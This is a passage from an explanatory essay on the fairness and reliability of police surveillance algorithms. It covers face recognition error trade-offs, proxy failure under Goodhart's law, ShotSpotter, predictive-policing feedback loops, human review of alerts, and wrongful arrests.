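A wrong alert seems to be the more serious unfairness, because an innocent woman who gets stopped loses something she was entitled to, while a wanted man who gets caught loses an advantage he wasn't entitled to. The Essex force was still right to pause, since it couldn't yet know which of the two problems it had.

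### Equal error rates and equally reliable alerts

Better software would reduce these gaps, but another conflict would remain even if the software made errors at the same rate for everyone. Suppose the station's travellers belong to two groups of equal size, and the cameras scan 500,000 faces from each over ten days. Of these faces, 160 in group A and 40 in group B belong to listed people.

| | Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are correct |
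|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 144 | 500 | 0.1% | 22% |
| Group B, same error rates | 40 | 36 | 500 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Group B, equally reliable alerts | 40 | 36 | 125 | 0.025% | 22% |

When the error rates are the same for both groups, innocent travellers in each are equally likely to set off a false alert. But an alert about someone in group B is much less likely to be right, so officers who trust all alerts equally will be wrong more often when they approach people in group B. To make the alerts equally reliable while finding the same share of listed people, the police would have to cut group B's false alerts to 125. An innocent traveller in group A would then be four times as likely to set off a false alert as one in group B.

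The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is a matter of arithmetic. Write b for the base rate in a group, t for its true-positive rate, f for its false-positive rate and r for the share of alerts that are correct. Then

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − r)/r × t

If two groups have the same t and r but different values of b, they must also have different values of f, unless the software never raises a false alert or never finds anyone. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give people risk scores instead of a yes or no.

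Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both measures of fairness were reasonable, but because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, no score could have satisfied both unless it predicted perfectly.

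Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters more. For cameras in a public place, there is a good case for equal false-positive rates, because the traveller never agreed to a search and cares about her own risk of being stopped. Equal reliability matters more to officers, who need to know how far to trust an alert. The police could try to get closer to equal reliability by using a stricter threshold for group B, but the software would then have to sort every passer-by by ethnicity. It would probably also miss more of the listed people in group B, which would violate the requirement of equal true-positive rates.

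The comparison with COMPAS is imperfect because the police partly choose the base rate at the station. They decide how many people to put on a watchlist, within whatever rules govern who may be listed, whereas a court does not decide how many defendants will reoffend.

That choice also affects the errors. In the laboratory's tests, most false matches were between people of the same sex and ethnic group, and its collection held equal numbers of each, which a real watchlist probably won't. If group A has four times as many faces on the list as group B, its innocent members have roughly four times as many people to be mistaken for. They would therefore set off roughly four times as many false alerts, even if the alerts were equally reliable for both groups and the software had no bias in comparing any two faces. This result is close to the first and third rows of the table.

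Testing the software can't show whether this is happening. Essex Police say they do not routinely collect data on the ethnic make-up of their watchlists because only crime data and intelligence determine who goes on them. The force reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of a disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. That review is useful, but it doesn't show whether the watchlist exposed one group to more false alerts than another.

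Selection is easier to see when officers choose whose face to scan. In South Wales, they can photograph a person with a phone and compare the picture with police databases. *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports figures that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, covering 271 people whom officers scanned in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of the population. The numbers are small, and most scans followed a suspicion of crime, which may or may not have been well founded. The force says the figures raise concerns and is reviewing its approach. An algorithm with identical error rates for every group would not have changed these percentages, because officers chose whom to scan before the algorithm compared any faces.

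## When a measure of danger is the wrong measure

Equal error rates don't help people whom a system flags correctly for the wrong thing. Suppose police want to catch smugglers and set their software to flag any car that goes to the border and back within a day. A woman makes that trip to visit her mother. The cameras and software correctly identify her number plate and route, and officers search her car. Every part of the system has worked, but short trips were only a proxy for smuggling.

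This is proxy failure, in which the system follows its specification but the specification measures something other than what its writers meant to measure. In an ordinary error, the system measures incorrectly, as when cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether perfect measurement would prevent the mistake. A system that measured perfectly would have let Thompson walk past, but it would still flag the woman visiting her mother. More cameras would make things worse for her because they would record more of her trips.

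### Goodhart's law

Surveillance systems must rely on proxies, but a proxy that works well at first may stop working once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

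In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail when people rely on it. Gaming is the best known. If smugglers learn that police flag short trips, they can stay a second night. Officers whose commander grades them on arrests can also game that measure by making easy arrests.

The other three ways don't require anyone to cheat. Extreme values can mean something different from moderate ones. A driver who goes to the border once a month may be slightly more likely to be smuggling than one who never goes, but a driver who goes every day probably works there. A very high score also usually reflects some bad luck as well as danger, so the people with the highest scores tend to be less dangerous than their scores suggest. Finally, changing a proxy may not change its target. A city with less gun crime gets fewer emergency calls about gunshots, but a city can't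 reduce gun crime by not answering those calls.

A proxy can also be poor before anybody acts on it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) argue that police records reflect where the police look and whether residents trust them enough to call, as well as how much crime there is. Software trained on such records therefore predicts "future policing, not future crime".

### Suspicious driving

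The US Border Patrol treats short trips to the border as suspicious. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe a network of licence plate readers that reaches far into the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Back roads and rental cars can also count against a driver. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

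Border Patrol agents often ask local police to stop a flagged car for a minor traffic offence. In February 2025, at the Border Patrol's request, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He drove for a small firm that carries goods to families in Mexico. Officers found no contraband, but they found thousands of dollars in cash and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. According to his supervisor, the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. The police had used his route as a proxy for smuggling and, after finding no contraband, treated his cash as evidence of laundering.

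In 2022, deputies near San Antonio held Alek Schott of Houston by the road for more than an hour after a similar tip. He had spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a colleague for business. The deputies searched his car and found nothing, which one of them said is what happens "nine times out of 10."

Two fruitless stops can't show how often the flags are wrong, and the insiders who spoke to Tau and Burke gave conflicting accounts. A former agent who worked on the programme in California claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another region knew of no successful seizure based on licence plate patterns alone.

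The lower estimate is easier to believe if police rely on the flags alone. Suppose a million cars use a road, 100 of them carry contraband, and 80 of those 100 make a quick trip to the border. If only 1% of the other drivers do the same, police who stop everyone fitting the pattern would search about 10,000 innocent people to find 80 smugglers. To reach a success rate of 85%, police would need some other way to narrow the list enormously. In California that may have been the agent's experience, which an algorithm in another region would not have.

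The Border Patrol could settle the matter by recording the outcome of every flag. But its secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check, because police may report only the traffic offence or use a vague phrase such as "subsequent to prior knowledge", as the deputy in Schott's case does for these tips. A fruitless search then looks like an ordinary speeding stop. The Border Patrol's parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection, argues that releasing records would help people avoid detection. That argument has some force under Goodhart's law, since smugglers who know the pattern can change it. However, the agency could publish how many drivers it flagged and how many had contraband without revealing the pattern. The total number of people stopped remains unknown.

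Such stops seem to be spreading. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) lists cases in several states and describes Department of Homeland Security teams that flag people for stops and searches because of their "financial activity patterns". Unusual spending, like unusual driving, usually isn't a sign of danger.

### Gunshots and gun crime

Proxy failure can be harder to identify when people disagree about what a system is for. ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out likely shots, a company employee listens to the recording, and police go to the location if the employee confirms the alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 confirmed alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of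 a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

SoundThinking replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the alert is itself evidence of gunfire. It says officers may find nothing because they arrive late, the gunman has picked up the cartridge cases, or witnesses won't talk. The company puts false positives at 0.5% across all its customers over four years, citing the analytics firm Edgeworth.

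Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. A system might detect gunfire almost perfectly and still send police to thousands of places where there is nothing left for them to do. That would be a success if Chicago wanted a map of gunfire, but gunfire was a poor proxy for evidence that prosecutors could use, and would have been even with better microphones.

The 0.5% is still hard to accept. Counting false positives requires knowing whether a gun was fired when officers found nothing, and SoundThinking does not explain how Edgeworth knew. If an alert counted as correct unless the police complained, most alerts that led officers to nothing would have raised the accuracy figure. Setting off blanks and fireworks at known times and places would be a better test. The inspector general's percentage is also limited because it covers only ShotSpotter alerts. Officers responding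 to phone calls about gunshots face the same obstacles and may find evidence no more often.

SoundThinking also says the critics overlook the system's greatest use, saving lives. By its own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than emergency callers did in the same period. This is a serious argument, because an alert can help someone who is bleeding even if nobody is arrested. But the company doesn't say how many people survived because of the system, which would be more informative.

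The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites two studies of the effects of gunshot-detection microphones. In St Louis, police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the microphones were installed, but researchers could not attribute any significant fall in crime to them. Across 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016, ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. In 2024, a later audit by New York City's comptroller found that 13% of the alerts police answered in June 2023 were confirmed shootings. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024, but other cities still use the technology.

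Some officers also used the alerts to judge how dangerous a neighbourhood was, and then how dangerous a person walking through it was, although nobody had designed them for this. The inspector general's staff read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any particular alert. In ten of them, officers gave the number of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. One man had raised his middle finger at a police car and had something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie. Citing the alerts and local gang activity, the officers searched him for a gun and found none. Only about half the city's police districts had microphones, so people elsewhere could not come under suspicion in this way, however much shooting there was.

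### A list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago police tried to predict individuals' danger with the Strategic Subjects List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated its first version, which named 426 people. The software estimated how likely someone was to be murdered by counting how often they had been arrested alongside a person who later became a homicide victim, and how often alongside an associate of such a victim. For people with many of these links, the formula gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public. The proxy probably failed at these extreme values, with the estimates reflecting the fitted curve more than real danger. The designers capped the scores at "500+".

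Over the next year, 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were among the 426 people on the list. That is 0.7% of the list, 233 times the rate for the average resident, so the list did contain people in unusual danger. But it missed the other 402 victims, and 423 of the people on it were not killed that year.

District commanders got the names with almost no guidance on how to protect anyone. Most told their officers to contact the people on the list. Compared with similar people who were not on the list, those on it were 39% more likely to have some dealings with the police, and no less likely to be shot or killed. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure is based on only nine arrests among the people listed and five in the comparison group, so a few more or fewer arrests would change it a lot.

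Chicago police offered Saunders and colleagues the explanation that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so a score meant to find potential victims was being used to find culprits. The two groups overlap, but a man whose friends keep getting killed may never have fired a gun. Lum and Isaac describe how, in late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. If the score had correctly identified McDaniel as a potential victim, he needed protection more than a warning.

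Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped police identify more gunmen, but arrests can't establish that. If detectives start with the people on a list, they will arrest more of them, including any who are innocent. Anyone who then judges the list by arrests will overestimate its accuracy. Later versions used better models, and the developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" included arrests, the same doubt applies. Chicago retired the list in 2019.

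### How patrols shape the records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains how a feedback loop develops when software sends patrols to places with a lot of recorded crime.

Their simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Recorded crimes are balls in an urn, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the district it stands for. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. Any crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

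Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, and the urn starts with one red ball for A and one black ball for B. The first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If the officer goes to A and finds a crime, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next patrol goes to A with a probability of two-thirds. Another find in A raises it to three-quarters. As the balls pile up, each new one makes less difference and the split settles down. From this start, every final split is equally likely, so there is one chance in five that one of the districts ends up with at least 90% of the patrols. The mistake won't show in the records, because a district with 90% of the patrols will also have about 90% of the recorded crime.

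A police force with a long history starts with more balls in the urn. If 600 are red and 400 are black, the split will stay close to 60 to 40 permanently, whether A once had more crime or a previous commander just disliked the area.

Suppose a day's patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Each pile of balls grows in proportion to its size, but B's grows slightly faster and eventually becomes far larger than A's. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols approaches 100%, when in proportion to its crime it should be 52%.

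The proof concerns the very long run. If the piles start equal and chance is ignored, B's pile would have to become about 31 billion times larger before B got nine patrols in ten, which would take longer than any city will keep records. A wider gap in crime speeds up the shift. So does dropping old crimes from the data, because each new crime then counts for more. PredPol, then the best-known software of this kind, used only a limited window of past crimes. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with figures from two districts in Oakland, California, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols were going to the district with 57% of the crime.

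Whether that is a failure depends on the objective. If the aim is to find as many crimes as possible, an officer who always goes to the busier district does better than one who divides her time. Ensign and colleagues assume a different objective, that each district should get patrols in proportion to its crime. Most police forces would probably say they want this too, since they could hardly tell the people of A that they will get no patrols because B has slightly more crime. But software that assigns patrols based on recorded finds serves the first objective, even if the force says it wants the second.

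Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in whether or not an officer is nearby. If calls and crimes found by patrols have equal weight, the model's equations give the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, fairly close to the correct 57%. This assumes that calls match the true amount of crime everywhere, which won't be true in a district where people avoid the police.

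### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball is the other colour. The more often police visit a district, the more of their finds there the software ignores. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, although B has slightly more crime:

| | District A | District B |
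|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of finding a crime on each patrol | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of finds that the software keeps | 10% | 90% |
| Finds kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The raw finds make A look eight times as bad as B. The correction restores the true ratio of 10 to 11, and patrols can shift towards B. Reports from residents don't need correcting, because patrols did not produce them. Police could use the method without knowing how the software works, since it changes only the input data. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to a simulation of PredPol, the predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

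The correction accounts for how often police visit a district, but not for what they do there. If officers search teenagers' pockets in A and wave to them in B, they will find more drug offences per hour in A even if the teenagers carry the same things. The software would treat this as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if the crimes police find and residents report don't track the true crime rate. A force would also have to record whether patrols found each crime or residents reported it.

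### Oakland and Los Angeles

The urn model shows what could happen under its assumptions. Two studies of PredPol come closer to real policing, and people often cite one to rebut the other.

Lum and Isaac tested what PredPol would do with Oakland's records of drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a statistical model of the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

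The researchers then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With each day, the algorithm predicted that crime would be more concentrated in the places where it had already sent officers.

PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drugs because a health survey could provide an independent comparison. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. She adds that the feedback result holds even if the map of drug use is wrong. That is true, but the result does depend on the assumed 20% increase in recorded crime. The simulation can show that unrepresentative records lead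 to unrepresentative patrols, but not how much extra crime real officers would have found.

That requires data from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but also roughly twice as much crime. The number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

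Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and served as directors. Randomisation makes it harder for that interest to distort the result, but the interest could still influence the choice of what to compare. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study found that the software did no worse than human analysts. If the analysts' maps were biased, equally biased software would produce the same finding. The study also counted arrests, not stops or searches, so it would have missed a rise in encounters like Schott's.

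Another limit of the experiment matters more for feedback loops. The algorithm and the analyst alternated within the same divisions, so they shared the same records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, the analyst would have used the distorted records the next day, and the comparison would have shown no difference. A better test would give the software to some divisions for several years and withhold it from others.

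The two results are compatible. The Los Angeles software used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims. Lum and Isaac used drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if software used arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. The data a police force uses therefore seems to matter more than which company made the software. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and neither study describes a system the city uses today.

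Newer evidence suggests that how far back the software's crime data goes also matters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with hotspot maps based on either recent or long-term crime. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average, but its treatment of different areas grew unequal faster. With long-term maps, the inequality grew much more slowly, which fits the behaviour of the urn when it keeps all its balls. A police force that tested the software for a few months might therefore choose PredPol, and find several years later that it had picked the method whose inequality grows fastest. However, the pattern depended on how crime in the city changed.

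Police still use predictions of this kind. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a model that West Midlands Police, in England, use to predict knife crime. The paper warns that arrests are an especially poor proxy for offences that officers discover only by stopping and searching someone, and notes that there is little research on how accurate maps of predicted crime are. A force could send a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random. Those patrols would probably catch fewer offenders, but the force would learn how much crime there is where its software never sends anyone.

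## What human review can prevent

When critics point to an AI system's mistakes, officials usually answer that a person checks every result, as the Home Office did about bias in the Police National Database. That check can be anything from an officer glancing at two photographs and tapping "confirm" to a detective spending a week finding out where the suspect was.

Review can prevent a wrongful response only if the reviewer has independent evidence, time to look at it, the skill to judge it, and the power to stop the response. Independent evidence is something other than the software's own output, such as a work rota that puts the suspect in another town. Even with all of these, the reviewer still has to use that power. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the match but questioned him anyway.

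### Experiments on face matching

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's answer even when the evidence points the other way. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested for it in 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer studied 12 difficult pairs of faces and rated how sure they were that both pictures showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said was an earlier decision by a computer or another human. In fact, each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

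| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted to see before saying "same", but didn't make them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. A label from a human had the same effect as one from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. So the problem may have more to do with being given an answer first than with the answer coming from a machine.

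At the station, every alert presents two faces to the operator as a match, so the 25% figure applies. An operator who performed like these volunteers would reject three out of four false alerts. That would make review well worth having, but the estimate is rough because the volunteers were untrained and had no time limit.

People seem to rely more on face recognition software when conditions are harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this for covered faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports it for hurried decisions. An operator may face both conditions at once.

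Details about the suspect can also affect what people see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates. Each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score in one task and randomly assigned biographical details in the other. People thought the candidate with the high score, or with details that suggested guilt, looked most like the perpetrator. British Transport Police's alerts include the reason the person is wanted. Officers need to know this before they approach someone who may be violent, but it doesn't help them compare two faces, so the software could withhold it until the operator has decided whether the faces match. Some forensic laboratories already work in this order, which they call linear sequential unmasking.

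Some evidence suggests that reviewers can do better by trusting the software more. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person errs on 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces in standard tests, while many modern systems are right more than 99.9% of the time. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who worked with a simulated system did worse than the system alone, because they often overruled it when it was right and missed its errors. In the newer study, people who trusted automation more gained more from its help.

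That lesson suits a passport gate, where nearly every traveller is the person in the passport, but trusting the system has drawbacks even there. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes experiments in which only 10% of pairs were mismatches. When the system gave only the label "match", people were more likely to accept a pair and were too confident about it. On the concourse, by contrast, about six alerts in seven are wrong at the station's lower threshold.

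### Officers in the van

Police operators have training and real suspects to find, so they might do better or worse than volunteers. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, draws on two studies of early police trials. Researchers sat with operators for 35 hours in South Wales and more than 50 in London.

At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the software raised 2,632 alerts and operators judged only 78 of them credible, rejecting 97%. In the other South Wales deployments up to March 2018, they accepted 80 of 268, or about 30%. In six London deployments they accepted 27 of 43, or 63%, and identity checks confirmed nine of the 27. (Not all of the other 18 were necessarily mistakes, because officers lost some people in the crowd.)

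Operators may reject many matches because they are careful or because the software is terrible, and both were probably partly true in Cardiff. Many of its watchlist pictures were poor, so bad matches may have been easy to spot. But the London operators also had reasons to accept matches. One officer told a briefing that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Alerts were rare and the days were long, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom may have made operators more tempted to act on an alert. In South Wales, operators read high similarity scores aloud even though trainers had told them to ignore the scores.

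Two operators usually sat in each van, which sounds like a double check. In London, however, whenever the two disagreed, they always ended up sending officers after the person. Suppose each operator at the invented station performs like Howard's volunteers with a "same person" label, and they judge independently. At the lower threshold, with about 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones a day, the results would be:

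| Who must approve | False alerts approved | Correct alerts approved |
|---|---|---|
| A single operator | 25 | 13 |
| Either of two operators | 44 | 17 |
| Both of two operators | 6 | 9 |

Under the London practice, adding a second operator would send officers after more innocent people. Requiring both operators to agree would protect innocent people far better but miss half the wanted people. Real pairs would differ less from a single operator than the table suggests, because both operators find the same faces confusing and hear each other's opinions.

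Time was also short. In Leicester Square, the radio and tablets failed after an alert, so an officer jumped out of the van and chased the man on foot. He had decided almost instantly. On reflection, the man he chased clearly looked different from the man on the watchlist, who had moles and eyes of another colour.

### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, software that looks for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

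- **7.04 pm:** Omnilert sends an alert.
- **7.05–7.06 pm:** The school system's director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7.17 pm:** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- **7.23 pm:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

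Allen told a local television station that about eight police cars came, according to ABC 17 News. Officers pointed guns at him, and he wondered whether he was about to die.

The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but cancelling an alert in Omnilert did not stop anyone from calling the police some other way. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, and that the principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the student's hand. The inspector general also found that anyone doing this on a phone could miss the later text cancelling the alert, and that the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

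The school system says it sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes", so the principal saw a picture of a possible gun but had no part in deciding whether it was one. It is hard to blame someone in that position for calling an officer. The police were better placed to catch the mistake, since one of their own staff had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal's call. But patrol cars went to the school in response to a report of a person with a weapon, which is a much stronger claim than an alert that three people had rejected.

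The school system has told administrators to contact its safety director if they have concerns, but the principal had tried to reach safety staff that evening. The inspector general's recommendation that everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages seems more useful, because they would all see the alert in the same format. A dispatcher could also be required to check an alert's status before sending armed officers.

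Software can make more errors with one group without recording who belongs to it. The inspector general found no racial bias because the software looks at objects and ignores race, but that reason is insufficient. Allen is Black, and his grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called if the students on the bench had been white. No one could answer that by testing the software.

Even so, the Kenwood case partly supports human review. Omnilert has sent the county's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without reviewers, officers might have gone to schools thousands of times unnecessarily.

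### Arrests after a face match

American police often use retrospective facial recognition searches, after which a detective has days to check the match and usually has to persuade a judge to issue an arrest warrant. These conditions are much better for human review than those at a live facial recognition van in Leicester Square, yet innocent people still go to jail.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman who spent six months in jail, the fourteenth known wrongful arrest in the United States linked to facial recognition. Jalil Richardson spent over 50 days in jail in Florida on a charge of stealing a vehicle. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina, according to Common Dreams. The sheriff's office called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox". Randal Reid,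 from Georgia, was jailed for nearly a week over a false match in Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that he received $200,000.

In several of these cases, independent evidence existed, but nobody looked for it or passed it on. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, says the police warrant application omitted that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home, and that a search of number plate records had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. If so, the judge reviewed the case without key evidence.

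Asking a witness to pick the suspect from a set of photographs is also a weak safeguard. The facial recognition software selected him because he looks like the person in the surveillance image, so an honest witness may well choose him for the same reason.

A federal judge in Kentucky has now ruled on this kind of review in a lawsuit over a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and that prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, his department's policy already treated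 matches as leads that could not establish identity on their own.

Fourteen cases don't give an error rate. Nobody knows how many matches detectives checked and threw out, or how many innocent people pleaded guilty.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argues that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because a government can answer any objection to the software by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human gets the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

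The cases above fit this pattern closely. Osorio is suing the detective. At Kenwood, officials maintained that Omnilert had worked as intended, and the school system responded by retraining staff.

Some reviewers do catch errors in large numbers. Operators in Cardiff rejected more than 2,500 alerts in a few days. Howard and colleagues also point to a better design for cases where there is time. A trained examiner compares the faces without knowing the software's answer, and someone else then combines the two judgements. Earlier research had found that this improves accuracy.

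Green could answer that Cardiff supports him, because a system that needs people to throw out 97% of its alerts was not ready for use, and the promise of review helped get it deployed. That seems right about Cardiff, but it doesn't show that review is useless for better software. Green doesn't propose removing people. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A well-designed review should be able to pass that test, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

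### When review works as a constraint

Human review constrains a response only if the response cannot start without the reviewer's approval. If she is late, undecided or out of contact, nothing happens. A cancellation must also reach everyone who could start the response by another route. A real gunman would benefit from the delay too, so this rule suits arrests for cheque fraud better than alerts about weapons.

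The evidence a reviewer needs before approving a face match depends on what her approval allows. Comparing the two faces carefully may be enough if it only allows an officer to walk over and ask a question. For an arrest, she should have at least one fact that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as a phone record or a work rota, and she should have to tell the judge about any evidence against the match.

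The time operators have to review each alert depends on the system's settings as much as on staffing. At the station's lower threshold, the system produces an alert about every eight minutes over a 16-hour day. If the police made the watchlist ten times longer, operators would get about one a minute, and a check that used to work could become a formality without any change to the review rules.

A police force could measure how well its operators catch false matches by mixing known false matches in with the real alerts and counting how many the operators approve. It would cancel each approved test alert before officers acted on it. If operators approved 50 out of 200, the force would know that human review missed a quarter of false matches of that kind, and it could publish that figure beside the software's error rates.

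Human review can't prevent an unjustified stop if the reviewer is asked only whether the alert is accurate. For example, if a system flags a woman who is visiting her mother near the border, a reviewer who checks the alert will find no error in it and will approve the stop.

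## When an AI system should report or escalate

A reviewer who confirms that an alert is accurate still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the station's chat assistant flags the passenger who typed that he was going to kill his brother for missing the train. A staff member reads the message and agrees that he made a threat. She could ignore it, ask him whether he is all right, or call the police, and knowing that the alert was accurate doesn't help her choose.

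Reporting means telling an authority, such as the police, about someone so that it can act. Escalation means choosing a stronger response than the current one, such as sending armed officers instead of an unarmed constable. In either case, people may do too little about a real danger and fail to prevent a death, or do too much about a harmless person, as when officers pointed guns at Taki Allen because of a bag of crisps.

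A simple calculation shows how these errors trade off. Write p for the probability that the threat is real, L for the harm that a report would prevent if it is, and C for the harm that a report would do if it isn't. On average, reporting does more good than harm if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

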